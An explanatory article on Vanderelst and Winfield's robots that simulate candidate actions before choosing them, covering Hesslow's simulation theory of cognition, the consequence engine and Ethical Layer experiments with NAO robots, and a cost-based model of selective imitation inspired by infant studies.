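# Dieter Vanderelst's work on robots that simulate actions before choosing them

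## The simulation theory of cognition and its use in robots

Dieter Vanderelst is a researcher at the University of Cincinnati who mainly studies how bats find their way by echo. Between about 2016 and 2018 he also worked with Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, on small humanoid robots that simulate actions before carrying them out. They drew on the simulation theory of cognition, which holds that thinking reuses the brain's systems for moving and perceiving while the body stays still. They applied the theory to how a robot might foresee harm and how it might tell which parts of a demonstration are worth copying.

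### Vanderelst and the papers

According to his page in the University of Cincinnati's staff directory, Vanderelst has a master's degree in theoretical psychology from Ghent, another in artificial intelligence from Leuven, and a doctorate in biology from Antwerp, completed in 2012. He held research fellowships in Antwerp and at the University of Bristol, and worked at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory on ethics and verification in autonomous systems. Verification here means checking systematically that a system stays within stated limits. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, supported the work through a grant called "Verifiable Autonomy". Vanderelst then moved to Cincinnati.

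Vanderelst's joint work with Winfield consists of a handful of papers. *Rational imitation for robots* (Winfield and Vanderelst, 2016), a conference paper, presented a formal model of selective copying, tested on two humanoid robots. The 2017 journal version sets out the cost difference model, a rule for finding which steps of a demonstration matter. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, online 2017, print 2018) introduced the Ethical Layer, an extra layer of control that simulates a robot's options and can override its controller. In "The Dark Side of Ethical Robots", a 2016 preprint and 2018 conference paper, they warned that the same mechanism could be used to cause harm.

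Calling these papers a "research program" is slightly generous. On his website, Vanderelst now describes his research as the study of bats and of how animals act intelligently on poor sensory information. The directory entry mentions models of human cognition as a further interest, but its publication lists include none of the papers with Winfield. They do include a 2018 paper with Herbert Peremans on whether a bat could catch prey by reactive pursuit, which is nearly the opposite of the question he pursued with robots.

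### Thinking as suppressed action

Germund Hesslow, a neuroscientist at Lund University who also has a doctorate in philosophy, first published the theory in 1994. He started from the anatomical observation that all mammalian brains share a basic design and that the human brain does not seem to contain a special structure for thought. In *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* (2012), Hesslow argues that thought needs no such structure because it uses the circuits that already handle movement and perception.

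Consider ordinary behaviour first. A situation S1 causes activity s1 in the sensory areas of the brain. This prompts the frontal lobes to prepare a response, r1, which becomes a visible movement, R1. The movement changes the situation to S2, the senses register the change as s2, and a new response follows:

S1 → s1 → r1 → R1 → S2 → s2 → r2 → R2

An animal that often makes this movement in this situation will meet S2 each time, and its brain comes to associate r1 with s2. After that, preparing the movement is enough. The brain readies r1 but suppresses R1, and the association produces activity resembling what the senses would have registered had the movement gone ahead. Since s2 normally prompts r2, another covert action follows, and the outside world drops out of the chain:

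s1 → r1 → s2 → r2 → s3 → …

In principle, this chain can continue indefinitely or until an external stimulus interrupts it. Its actions can also be very coarse. In Hesslow's example of imagining a trip to Paris, the single covert step "going to Paris" evokes an image of the Eiffel Tower without the walking and boarding in between.

Hesslow applies the scheme to a maze experiment that Edward Tolman and Henry Gleitman published in 1949. Rats explored a T-shaped maze with a dark box at the end of the left arm and a light box at the end of the right, both with food. The experimenters then gave the rats electric shocks in a separate dark chamber. Back in the maze, the rats went straight to the right, although nothing bad had happened to them on the left. On Hesslow's account, when a rat at the junction begins to prepare a left turn, the preparation evokes the sight of the dark box, which evokes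 fear, and the fear stops the turn. An alternative explanation is that the rats consulted a mental map and drew an inference.

The evidence for the simulation theory is uneven. There is good evidence for suppressed action. People who imagine moving a hand show increased activity in the front of the frontal lobes, as people who really move it do, but only real movement activates the primary motor cortex. One patient with damage to both parietal lobes, when asked only to imagine a hand movement, made the movement without knowing it. There is also direct evidence for simulated perception, such as increased activity in the visual cortex when people imagine flashes of light. Hesslow concedes that there is little direct evidence for the link from a prepared action to its expected sensations, so he relies on indirect findings. For instance, people judge better how far a glass of water can tip before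 it spills if they imagine tipping it themselves. This link matters most to roboticists, but they can build it whether or not brains have it.

### Symbols, models and other minds

A program that reasons over abstract symbols would treat the maze differently. It might store the statements "the left arm leads to a dark box" and "dark boxes give shocks", and derive by rule that it should turn right. Those statements don't resemble the sight of a box. Vanderelst and Winfield placed the earlier designs for ethical robots in this tradition because those designs used logic to check whether a proposed behaviour satisfied fixed constraints. They wanted a robot that would instead predict what an action leads to and judge the result.

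Vanderelst and Winfield read Hesslow loosely, however. They say that thinking requires a "grounded model of the environment". Hesslow grants that his theory is compatible with internal models but avoids the term because he thinks it suggests more explanatory power than it has. He also insists that the same neural mechanisms do the acting and the simulating, whereas the Bristol architecture puts simulation in a separate module beside the controller. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledged this. They explained that cognitive scientists had mostly left the workings of simulation unspecified, so they designed the module from an analysis of what it had to do. The words "inspired by" in their title are therefore accurate, and the success of such a robot is not evidence that Hesslow is right about brains.

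The simulation theory of mind has almost the same name as the simulation theory of cognition, but it concerns how we understand other people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation*, a chess player predicts her opponent's move by imagining that she has the opponent's beliefs and goals, using her own decision-making to choose a move, and attributing that decision to the opponent. Hesslow separates his theory from this one, which he traces to a 1986 paper by Robert Gordon, although he thinks the mechanism he describes probably plays a part in understanding others. A person could accept either theory and reject the other. The distinction matters for robots because a robot that must predict a human has no human decision-making process to reuse. Vanderelst and Winfield accept this and call for a separate model of the human, which they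 think may be the hardest component to build.

### Robots that simulate themselves

In robots, internal simulation means running a model of the robot and its surroundings to predict what an action would lead to. The self-model is the part that represents the robot's own body and controller. Vanderelst and Winfield take the term "functional imagination" from Hugo Gravato Marques and Owen Holland. Marques, Holland and Newcombe (2008), in *A Modelling Framework for Functional Imagination*, had already defined it as an embodied agent's ability to simulate its own behaviours, predict their sensory consequences, and "extract behavioural benefit from doing so". Under this definition, a robot that ran simulations but then acted as it would have done anyway would not qualify.

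In *Internal simulation of perception*, Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005) made the closest attempt to build what Hesslow had described. They tested whether a robot could drive "blindfolded", using its own predictions in place of sensor readings. The robot was a software simulation of the Khepera, a wheeled machine about 55 millimetres across. In their first experiments, they evolved neural networks to follow corridors and to predict the next sensor readings as accurately as possible. Blindfolded, the robot missed turns and once turned the wrong way. Its short-range front sensors became active so rarely that a network could score well by predicting no change, even though that prediction is wrong when the robot is approaching a wall.

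For the second series they gave the robot a longer-range sensor and a simpler world, a circuit of four equal corridors with a visible rod at the end of each. They evolved a steering network first, scoring it at every time step by

f = v_l + v_r − |v_l − v_r|

where v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels. The sum rewards speed and the subtracted term penalises turning. Then they evolved a prediction network using the same score, with the steering network now receiving only predicted input. Accuracy no longer earned anything. The best blindfolded robot drove a whole circuit, more than 100 time steps with four well-timed turns, on almost the same path it had taken with its sensor working.

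The predictions behind this drive did not look much like the real sensor readings, and the researchers never found a prediction network whose output did. Part of the made-up input had become a counter of the steps remaining before the next change of direction. Many other blindfolded runs ended in collisions. Ziemke and colleagues wondered whether "simulation of perception" was the right description. A prediction can guide behaviour without depicting what lies ahead, but engineers cannot learn from such a prediction what the robot is about to meet.

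Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, then at Cornell University, used explicit simulation in a physical four-legged robot in 2006. The robot had eight motorised joints and no description of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement and recorded how its body tilted, and a search procedure generated 15 candidate self-models that could explain the readings. The robot then performed the movement for which the candidates' predictions differed most, since this would best tell them apart. Choosing movements this way gave the correct body plan more often than choosing them at random. After 16 rounds of testing, the program used the best candidate to work out a gait. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot used the same procedure to detect the shorter limb and produce a new gait. The researchers could check each candidate by looking at it, because it was an explicit simulation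 of a body.

Winfield (2014) points out in *Robots with Internal Models* that that self-model covered the robot but not its environment. He credits Richard Vaughan and Mauricio Zuluaga with perhaps the first demonstration, also in 2006, of a robot that simulated both itself and its environment to anticipate and avoid unsafe actions.

Learned self-models have since become much more precise. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, fitted one to a real six-axis arm using camera images, joint readings and a few measured positions of the arm's end. It predicted the end's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, against 11.7 for a calibrated standard model. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a humanoid used a learned self-model to reach for targets, plan around collisions and reproduce a person's whole-body movements.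 It needed external support while reproducing the movements because the model captured its shape but not the physics of balance. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blurred or noisy images considerably degraded the performance of existing vision-based methods. Recovering most of the lost performance required additional image processing.

Simulating what could happen in a scene, rather than the shape of one's own body, is still a minority approach. *Imagination-Based Artificial Intelligence* (Gan, 2025) describes a system that recognises chairs by dropping a simulated person onto a simulated copy of the object and checking whether the person ends up seated. The system reached 97 per cent accuracy after training on 30 examples, yet Gan calls the approach relatively unknown.

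### Winfield's consequence engine

The Bristol robots build directly on the consequence engine, which Winfield proposed before his papers with Vanderelst. This module simulates each of a robot's possible next actions and predicts the results. A tracking system supplies the positions of the robot and nearby objects, and the motion of any that are moving. The module sets up its simulation to match, runs it for a fixed period with the first candidate action, records the final state, then resets the simulation and runs the next candidate. An evaluator then compares the outcomes and passes the acceptable actions to the robot's ordinary controller, which chooses among them.

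Winfield illustrates the loop with a robot that has a wall to its left and a deep hole straight ahead. It can go left, straight ahead or right, or stand still. In simulation, going left ends in a collision after 5 centimetres and going straight ahead ends in the hole after 10. Going right covers 20 centimetres safely, and standing still is also safe. The evaluator passes the two safe actions to the controller, which selects going right because that brings the robot nearer its destination.

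If a person is walking towards the hole, classifying the robot's actions only as safe or unsafe is not enough. Winfield's extension scores the danger to the robot and the human separately, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. Standing still scores 0 for the robot and 10 for the human, while moving into the person's path scores 4 for both because it causes a low-speed collision. Under a rule that puts the human's outcome first, the robot moves into the person's path.

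Winfield compares such a robot to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a Popperian creature, which tries out actions internally and discards the bad ones before they can hurt it. The robot also resembles Hesslow's rat, since in both a predicted bad outcome blocks an action already under consideration. But the rat can simulate a sequence of covert actions, whereas the robot's engine resets after each candidate and compares only single next actions.

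Christian Blum, a visiting doctoral student from the Humboldt University of Berlin, got the engine running on e-puck robots, small wheeled research machines, in the first half of 2014. Winfield reported in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) that it simulated about 30 possible actions every half second, each to about 70 centimetres ahead. The simulator, an existing two-dimensional program called Stage, ran on a laptop connected to the robot over Wi-Fi. Richer simulations take much longer to run. Winfield's chapter cites a complex humanoid whose internal model ran at about a quarter of real speed on a workstation, too slow to check an action before the robot needs to take it.

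## Choosing an action by simulating the alternatives

*Towards ethical robots* (Winfield, 2015) reports that Vanderelst rebuilt the consequence engine's whole architecture from scratch to move it from wheeled e-pucks to humanoid robots. The two kinds of robot had almost nothing in common. The new robots were NAOs, small programmable humanoids made by Aldebaran and suited to research on how robots and people interact. The Ethical Layer that Vanderelst and Winfield published in 2017 ran on NAOs.

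### One cycle of the Ethical Layer

Many robot controllers work at three levels. The top level sets a goal, such as delivering a package to room 221. The middle level breaks the goal into tasks, such as opening a door, and the lowest level turns the tasks into movements. The Ethical Layer is a fourth level that checks what the other three propose before the robot does it. Vanderelst and Winfield concede that people probably make ethical decisions with the same machinery as any other decision. They kept the layer separate because it can stop a bad action at the last moment, and because engineers can examine it without examining the rest of the controller.

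A cycle begins when the controller generates a few options. Vanderelst and Winfield thought a short list would be enough, partly because Donoso, Collins and Koechlin's 2014 model of human strategy choice fitted best if people compare no more than two or three strategies at a time. The Simulation Module then takes the current state of the robot, the human and the surroundings and predicts where each option would lead. It needs models of the robot's controller, the human and the world. Because the module can run a copy of the controller, it can test goals as well as movements. The copy turns a goal such as "deliver the package" into a series of movements, and the module simulates their outcome. Finally, the Evaluation Module reduces each outcome to a single number and signals to the controller which option to take or avoid.

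The first two steps would work equally well for a robot with no ethical rules. The rules are used only when the Evaluation Module turns a prediction into a number. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a preprint of the same work, says that the layer's organisation does not depend on which rules it enforces, as long as they judge actions by their consequences. Changing only the scoring can therefore make the same robot aggressive, as Robohub's *the dark side of ethical robots* explains.

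In practice, proposing options and scoring them are not fully separate. In the experiments, the controller proposed points on the human's path, where the robot could get in the way. Without such proposals, the robot would be much less able to rescue anyone, however good its scoring rule. Vanderelst and Winfield saw this problem in the preprint and suggested a dedicated module for generating options. In a factory, for instance, the module would make sure that the robot's options always included stopping a person who was approaching dangerous equipment. They also proposed a feedback loop that would let the layer request new options, such as warning someone before opening a door, if all the existing ones scored badly.

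### From positions to a score

Vanderelst and Winfield put two NAO robots in an arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres. Only the blue robot had the Ethical Layer. The red robot stood in for a human. Both robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. Two small tables marked locations A and B, and the experimenters designated one location as dangerous. Four overhead cameras tracked reflective beads on the robots' helmets 30 times a second, while the Ethical Layer ran about once a second. The blue robot could walk at about 8 centimetres per second and the red one at only 3, which made it easier for the blue robot to intercept the red one.

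Each robot turned its head towards its goal. The blue robot's controller compared the direction of the red robot's gaze with the directions of A and B, and used the closer match as the red robot's predicted destination. It then proposed up to five destinations for the blue robot: A, B and three evenly spaced points along the red robot's expected path. It left out any point that the blue robot could not reach before the red robot. If the red robot was standing still, it proposed only A and B.

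The simulation assumed that both robots would walk in straight lines at their estimated speeds and stop if they came too close to each other. From the predicted final positions, the module calculated a safety value for each robot:

I = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the robot's final distance in metres from the dangerous location. The value is 0.08 if the robot ends up at that location, 0.5 if it stops 25 centimetres away, and 0.92 if it stops half a metre away. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and report that other values give qualitatively similar results. The module also produced an obedience value, O, which was 1 if the blue robot carried out an order, −1 if it disregarded one, and 0 if it had no order.

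The scoring rule follows Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics. A robot must first keep humans from harm, then obey them, then protect itself. Vanderelst and Winfield used these laws because Asimov wrote them specifically for robots, and they did not expect them to suit every practical application, "if any". The desirability D of an option is:

D = I_robot + 0.75 × O, if I_human is above 0.75

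D = I_human, if I_human is 0.75 or below

The first line applies when the simulated human ends up more than about 36 centimetres from the danger. If the human ends up closer, the calculation leaves out the robot's own safety and any order it has received.

Suppose the red robot is standing somewhere safe and orders the blue robot into danger. If the blue robot obeys, it gets 0.08 for its own safety and 0.75 for obedience, a total of 0.83. The blue robot chooses to obey because refusing and staying safe would get it only about 1 − 0.75, or 0.25.

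The 0.75 has to be a multiplier, and smaller than 1, for the laws to rank in the right order. If 0.75 were subtracted instead, or obedience were given its full weight, disobeying would score below 0.08, the score for letting the human walk into danger. The robot would then follow its order and let the human come to harm.

The Evaluation Module enforces the best option only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Vanderelst and Winfield added this margin so that small fluctuations in the scores would not make the robot keep switching between actions.

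### The four experiments

The robots ran the same code in all four experiments. Only their starting goals, the dangerous location and the orders changed. The scores in the table follow from the formulas above.

| Experiment | Situation | Scores | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | B is dangerous and the blue robot is heading there. The red robot stands still. | A: 1.00; B: 0.08 | Went to A |
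| 2. Obedience | As in 1, but the red robot orders the blue robot to B. | B: 0.83; A: 0.25 | Went to B |
| 3. Human safety | A is dangerous and the red robot is walking there. The blue robot is heading for B. | Intercept: up to 1.00; B: 0.08 | Stopped the red robot, then went to B |
| 4. Safety against obedience | As in 3, but the red robot has ordered the blue robot to B. | Intercept: up to 0.25; B: 0.08 | Stopped the red robot, then went to B |

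Vanderelst and Winfield plot the robots' paths over five trials of the first experiment and present the other three experiments in the same way. In the third experiment, the blue robot came closer to the danger than the red robot did, giving up some of its own safety to protect the other. The preprint adds a useful control for the fourth experiment, which shows that the blue robot disobeyed only when it had a reason to. When A was safe, it left the red robot alone and went to B as ordered, even though B was now dangerous.

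The published 0.2 margin does not fit the fourth experiment, where interception beats obedience by at most 0.17, so the layer should not have overridden the order. The third experiment has a similar problem, because two interception points that both keep everyone safe will have nearly equal scores, and neither will lead by 0.2. In their preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield compared the best option with the worst instead of the next best, and the robots' behaviour fits that test better. They have published the code and data, so anyone can check which version the robots ran.

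Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes a harder case that exposed a weakness in the design. Two NAOs playing humans walked towards different dangers at the same time. The ethical robot started midway between them and had no rule for choosing whom to save. In three of five trials, it set off towards one and then turned to the other. Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive" and attributes this partly to the constant re-evaluation, which could produce a new choice every second. Re-evaluation is useful when circumstances change, but a robot that might save one person can end up saving nobody if it keeps switching between two.

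The experiments also made it unusually easy to tell where the "human" was going, since there were only two possible destinations and the red robot looked straight at the one it had chosen. In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), master's students at the University of Bergen, made this harder by rebuilding the set-up in software as a grid of 15 by 15 squares, some of them covered in lava. Their robot could see only which way the human was facing and how close the lava was. It intercepted humans who were heading for the lava, but in one variation it also tried to stop a human whose route passed safely beside it. A robot that cannot be sure of people's intentions will sometimes obstruct people who need no help, and the rule in the NAO experiments did not penalise this except for any disobedience involved.

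### Crossing a crowded corridor

In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), Blum, Winfield and Hafner used the consequence engine for a task with no ethical rule. Vanderelst was not an author. One e-puck had to cross a corridor about two metres long while five others moved around at random. The experimenters counted it as in danger whenever another robot came within 22 centimetres. It could move to points on a grid. The scoring favoured points nearer the far end and heavily penalised any action the simulation marked as dangerous.

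As in Blum's 2014 trials, the engine could simulate about 30 actions every half second. It could follow each one about 10 seconds into the future, because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. To save computing time, the engine ignored destinations and robots outside an area around the smart robot. Looking much further ahead would not have helped, because prediction errors grow with time and almost any action eventually leads to a dangerous encounter. A robot that looked far enough ahead would find no safe action and stay where it was.

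The researchers compared this robot with one that drove straight for the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something nearby. They ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation.

| Average per run | Real: reactive | Real: with engine | Simulated: reactive | Simulated: with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
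| Time to cross | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Simulations per time step | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | 8.6 |

Winfield's summary, *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (Robohub, 2018), reports that the time in danger fell from about 20 per cent to zero, which required 8 to 10 simulations per time step. That is close to the result in simulation, but the real robot still spent 2 per cent of its time in danger.

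The comparison somewhat favours the engine. The reactive robot's sensors reached only a few centimetres, so it could not detect a robot entering the 22-centimetre zone until that robot was almost touching it. The smart robot had its neighbours' positions from an overhead tracking system and exact information about how they were programmed. Giving the reactive robot the same tracking data would have made the comparison fairer. The experiment does show that the engine can run fast enough to be useful among several moving robots, and that its predictions can account for how those robots will react to the walls and to one another.

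The other robots did not anticipate anything, which also made them easier to predict. Winfield describes a follow-up in which two robots, each with a consequence engine, approached each other head-on. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth, each predicted that the other would continue straight ahead, and both turned into each other's path. They then sidestepped back and forth, as pedestrians sometimes do, before getting past.

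### How much of this is simulated thought?

Vanderelst and Winfield describe their Simulation Module as "ad hoc" and as a minimal form of functional imagination, but conclude that it meets Marques and Holland's requirements, including the ability to predict sensory states. That conclusion is generous. The NAO's module predicted where two robots would stop, how safe they would be there and whether the blue robot would have followed an order, but not what the blue robot would see or hear on the way. The NAO had no counterpart to the imagined dark box that stops Hesslow's rat.

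Vanderelst and Winfield's robot also differs from Hesslow's theory in how it predicts outcomes. Their preprint distinguishes between prediction by association, which uses stored links between actions and outcomes, and prediction by simulation, which runs a model forward. They class Ziemke and colleagues' neural network as association and their own NAO robot as simulation. But Hesslow's chain of covert actions depends on learned associations, so by this classification Ziemke's blindfolded robot is closer to his theory than the NAO is. The preprint also reports the same four experiments without mentioning the theory in its title or abstract. Vanderelst and Winfield seem to have used the theory more to interpret their design than to develop it.

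Vanderelst and Winfield offer simulation as an addition to logic-based methods. That seems right, since their desirability rule is itself a short piece of if-then logic applied to simulated outcomes. A robot that simulates first can judge a new situation correctly even if its designer didn't list every hazard in advance. Association usually needs less computation, but it depends on the stored links covering the situation.

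Robots can now learn much of what the Bristol group programmed by hand. In 2018 Blum and colleagues wrote that learned models could not yet match the detail and precision of their simulator. Chen and Tan's self-model shows that it is no longer safe to assume this for models of a robot's own body. A learned world model must also predict the robot's surroundings and the people in them. The NAO's straight-line model would fail when someone turned a corner, whereas a model trained on people's movements might anticipate the turn. However, an engineer can read the hand-written model's few assumptions and see where they will fail, which is much harder with a learned network like Ziemke's.

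Vanderelst's work on bats suggests when a robot or an animal can do without such models. In *Modeling bat prey capture in echolocating bats*, Vanderelst and Peremans (2018) built a computer model of a bat that chases insects by reacting to their echoes. It could catch erratically moving prey once it could turn its gaze independently of its flight direction, which kept the insect within its narrow sonar beam. In *A robotic model of efficient prey finding in the gleaning bat*, Vanderelst, Geipel and Peremans (2026) studied a bat that picks insects off leaves. Working out the position and orientation of every leaf would take the bat far too long, since most leaves are empty. Their robot, a sonar head on a jointed arm that moved along a three-metre track, steered to make the echo louder. Vanderelst told the University of Cincinnati that it did not need to know what a leaf or an insect was. Over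 more than 45 trials, it detected 98 per cent of the leaves with an artificial dragonfly and wrongly picked out 18 per cent of the empty ones, according to Popular Science's *A robot bat sheds new light on how they hunt in darkness*. Reacting works well here because the bat can use each new echo to correct its last movement, and a mistake only takes it to an empty leaf. The NAO, by contrast, had to act before the harm occurred, so it had nothing yet to react to.

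## Deciding what to copy from a demonstration

A robot that learns by watching has to decide which parts of what it sees to copy. If a person walks around a puddle to reach a door, a robot crossing the same ground on a dry day should head for the door and ignore the detour. But the detour might matter if the person made it with nothing in the way. Winfield and Vanderelst approached this problem through research on infants, who seem to tell the two cases apart early in their second year.

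### The lamp and the blanket

In 1988 the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-old infants an adult who leaned forward and lit up a box by touching it with their forehead. A week later, 8 of 12 infants did the same. None of the control infants, who hadn't seen the demonstration, tried it. The result is puzzling because pressing the box with a hand is easier.

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suspected that the infants had noticed the adult's free hands. They repeated the experiment with 27 infants. Some saw the adult drape a blanket over her shoulders, leaving her hands free, while others saw her pretend to be freezing and hold the blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 75 per cent of infants copied the head touch if her hands had been free, and 27 per cent if they had been occupied. (The better-known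 version in *Nature* the following year gives 69 and 21 per cent.) Forgetting does not explain the difference, because 6 of the 11 infants who did not copy the adult with occupied hands pointed at her, often smiling or giggling, before lighting the lamp by hand.

Psychologists call this pattern rational imitation. The observer copies an odd action when the demonstrator seems to have chosen it, but copies only the goal when circumstances forced the action. *The SocialAI School* (2023), a paper on artificial agents that learn socially, distinguishes imitation (learning the actions) from emulation (learning the ends). In these terms, a rational imitator switches between imitation and emulation.

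Malinda Carpenter and colleagues found a related effect in 2005. An adult made a toy mouse hop or slide across a table. The 18-month-olds who watched were less likely to copy the motion if a toy house stood at the end, presumably because they took the aim to be getting the mouse into the house. When there was no house, the motion itself seemed to be the aim.

### Copying to find out what an action costs

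Winfield and Vanderelst assume that the purpose of imitation is to acquire better "action policies", meaning series of subgoals that lead to a final goal, like the steps of a recipe. On that assumption, an infant who can already light the lamp by hand should ignore the head touch. In their explanation, many infants copy it anyway because an observer can only estimate how much effort an unfamiliar action takes. If an adult does something that seems to take needless effort, the estimate may be wrong. Trying the action once gives a better estimate, and the possible long-term gain from discovering a better method usually outweighs the effort of a trial.

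This fits the lamp experiment, in which every infant also pressed the lamp by hand. Of the 12 who copied the head touch, 9 used a hand first, which let them compare the two methods. Gergely and colleagues had already suggested that infants might repeat the head touch to discover the adult's reason for it, or to remind her of her funny action. Winfield and Vanderelst replaced the unknown reason with a cost, which a robot can calculate.

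They also cite findings that infants expect other people to minimise effort and pay more attention when someone does not. Older children copy plainly irrelevant steps even after an experimenter tells them not to copy anything "silly". Winfield and Vanderelst think such experiments induce a pathological kind of imitation. Outside the laboratory, adults are usually more efficient than infants, so infants should benefit from a habit of copying adults' odd actions.

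On this account, infants should also copy more from people they trust, and several studies suggest that they do. Before he worked in Bristol, Vanderelst modelled trust with Ahn and Barakova. In *Simulated Trust* (2009), they proposed that an animal could choose whom to learn from using only its own estimates of which actions bring rewards, without judging how successful the other animal is.

In the 2008 conference version, Vanderelst and colleagues simulated agents that faced four situations with four possible actions in each. Every agent kept an estimate of each action's reward and a trust value between 0 and 1. Its trust rose by 0.1 when it saw another agent choose an action that it rated above its own average choice, and fell by 0.1 otherwise. (The printed equation reverses these cases, but the intention is clear from the text.) The higher an agent's trust, the more each observation shifted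 its behaviour.

Without trust values that could change, beginners copied one another's mistakes and learned more slowly than they would have alone. With them, average trust dropped from 1 to about 0.6 while the agents learned for themselves, then recovered once their behaviour was worth copying. When two groups needed different actions in the same situations, a single trust value settled at 0.5 and neither group did well. Agents that kept a separate trust value for each group reached perfect scores. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) also starts from the danger of copying behaviour that doesn't suit the imitator. A stranger may be eating something intolerably spicy, or may be able to cross deep water that the imitator cannot.

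Vanderelst's two models of social learning seem to conflict. In the trust simulations, agents copy those who already act as they would. In the work with Winfield, a demonstration is worth copying because it differs from what the observer would have done. The ideas are compatible if the observer picks a demonstrator who agrees with it on familiar tasks, then copies what that demonstrator does differently on a new one. Winfield and Vanderelst cite the earlier work on trust, but their formula has no term for trust.

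### The cost difference model

An observer must first divide a continuous stream of movement into separate actions. It must then translate what it saw into terms that fit its own body, which roboticists call the correspondence problem. Winfield and Vanderelst assume that existing methods can handle both tasks. Their cost difference model covers the remaining step, working out the demonstrator's subgoals.

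The observer begins with a sequence of observed states, o, running from o₀ at the start to o_T at the end. It selects only the first and last of these, then plans how it would get from one to the other in the demonstrator's place. The plan, a, must respect C, the physical constraints on the demonstrator, such as an obstacle or a pair of occupied hands. The observer then calculates the cost difference:

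ΔE = |Ê(o) − Ê(a)| × S(o)

Ê(o) is the estimated energy required for the observed behaviour, and Ê(a) is the estimated energy required for the plan. S(o) is the salience of the demonstration, a weight that can make a striking outcome count for more than the movements before it.

If ΔE is below a threshold, τ, the final goal is enough to explain what the demonstrator did, and the observer stops searching. Otherwise, the observer adds the state halfway through the demonstration and plans again, passing through that state. Then it adds the quarter points, and so on. The nth round uses 1 + 2ⁿ⁻¹ states, so the first five rounds use 2, 3, 5, 9 and 17. When ΔE drops below τ, the observer takes the selected states, apart from the starting one, as the demonstrator's subgoals. It then plans its own route through them from its current position.

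For example, suppose a demonstrator walks 2.8 metres to reach a point 2 metres away. Suppose also that path length stands in for energy, salience is 1 and the threshold is 0.3 metres. These numbers are invented.

| | Open floor | Obstacle in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Observed path | 2.8 m | 2.8 m |
| Plan using start and goal only | 2.0 m | 2.7 m |
| ΔE | 0.8 m, so add a state | 0.1 m, so stop |
| Plan through the halfway point | 2.7 m | Not needed |
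| ΔE | 0.1 m, so stop | |
| Subgoals | Halfway point, then goal | Goal |

The demonstrator takes the same path in both columns. The observer copies the detour only on the open floor, where its own plan cannot account for the extra distance.

### Two robots and a detour

Winfield and Vanderelst tested the model with two NAOs, a blue demonstrator and a red imitator, in the arena they had used for the Ethical Layer. Small tables served as the goal and obstacles. The planning program covered the arena with a grid of points 10 centimetres apart, removed any point within half a metre of an obstacle, and found the shortest path through the rest. The researchers used path length as the cost, which is reasonable for robots walking at constant speed, and fixed salience at 1.

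| Condition | Demonstrator's path | Direct path | What the imitator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Straight | Open | Went straight to the goal |
| 2 | Detour | Open | Went to the halfway point, then the goal |
| 3 | Detour found by the planner | Blocked | Went straight to the goal |
| 4 | Same programmed detour as in 2 | Blocked | Went straight to the goal |

The imitator started from a different place, so the obstacles were not in its way in conditions 3 and 4. Condition 2 corresponds to the adult with free hands, and condition 3 to the adult with occupied hands. The robot copied selectively, as the infants had.

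In condition 4, the experimenters had programmed the demonstrator to take the detour, and it would have followed the same path without the obstacle. The imitator still treated the detour as forced by the obstacle. Winfield and Vanderelst acknowledge that the method does not take the demonstrator's intention into account. It finds the fewest subgoals that would explain the cost of the behaviour, and those may not be the demonstrator's actual subgoals.

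Winfield, writing alone in 2018, described the experiment more ambitiously, as one robot inferring another's intentions. He classed it under the simulation theory of mind because the imitator uses its own planner as a model of the demonstrator's, though he says he saw the connection only afterwards. The classification is fair, but the method was tested on an easy case, since both robots were NAOs and moved in the same way.

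In the second experiment, the researchers removed part of the imitator's planning grid, so it always took an unnecessary detour to the goal. The demonstrator, with a complete grid, walked straight there. Each observed position that the imitator added to its selected states also filled in a piece of its missing grid. Once it had selected five states, these pieces formed a corridor to the goal, ΔE fell below the threshold, and the imitator took the shorter route. Winfield and Vanderelst plot three trials.

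The absolute value in the formula makes this possible. The imitator's own plan was longer than the observed path, so subtracting the plan's length from the path's length gives a negative number. Without the absolute value, that number would be below the threshold from the start, and the imitator would have kept its old route. With it, the imitator copies surprisingly short paths as well as surprisingly long ones.

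A robot following this rule will therefore copy a pointless detour as well as a shortcut, and it cannot tell from ΔE which one it has copied. According to Winfield and Vanderelst's theory, the robot should find out by trying the action, measuring the energy it actually uses and keeping the better method. Their experiments stop once the imitator has copied the path, so they test how a robot might choose what to explore but not what it would learn from exploring.

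### What path length leaves out

The internal simulation here is simpler than the one in the Ethical Layer. It searches for the shortest path on a grid and does not predict how the robots will move or react to each other. Winfield and Vanderelst mention Hesslow's kind of simulation only as one way an observer might estimate a cost.

Because the model compares total costs, it misses any choice that leaves the total unchanged. If a demonstrator always passes to the left of a table and the right-hand route is equally long, the imitator will not learn to go left, even if the floor on the right is wet. Similarly, in Winfield and Vanderelst's recipe example, adding salt before or after the pasta takes the same energy, so a robot comparing energy would not learn the cook's preferred order. A measure of cost that included risk or time would help in some of these cases, and Winfield and Vanderelst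 allow for one.

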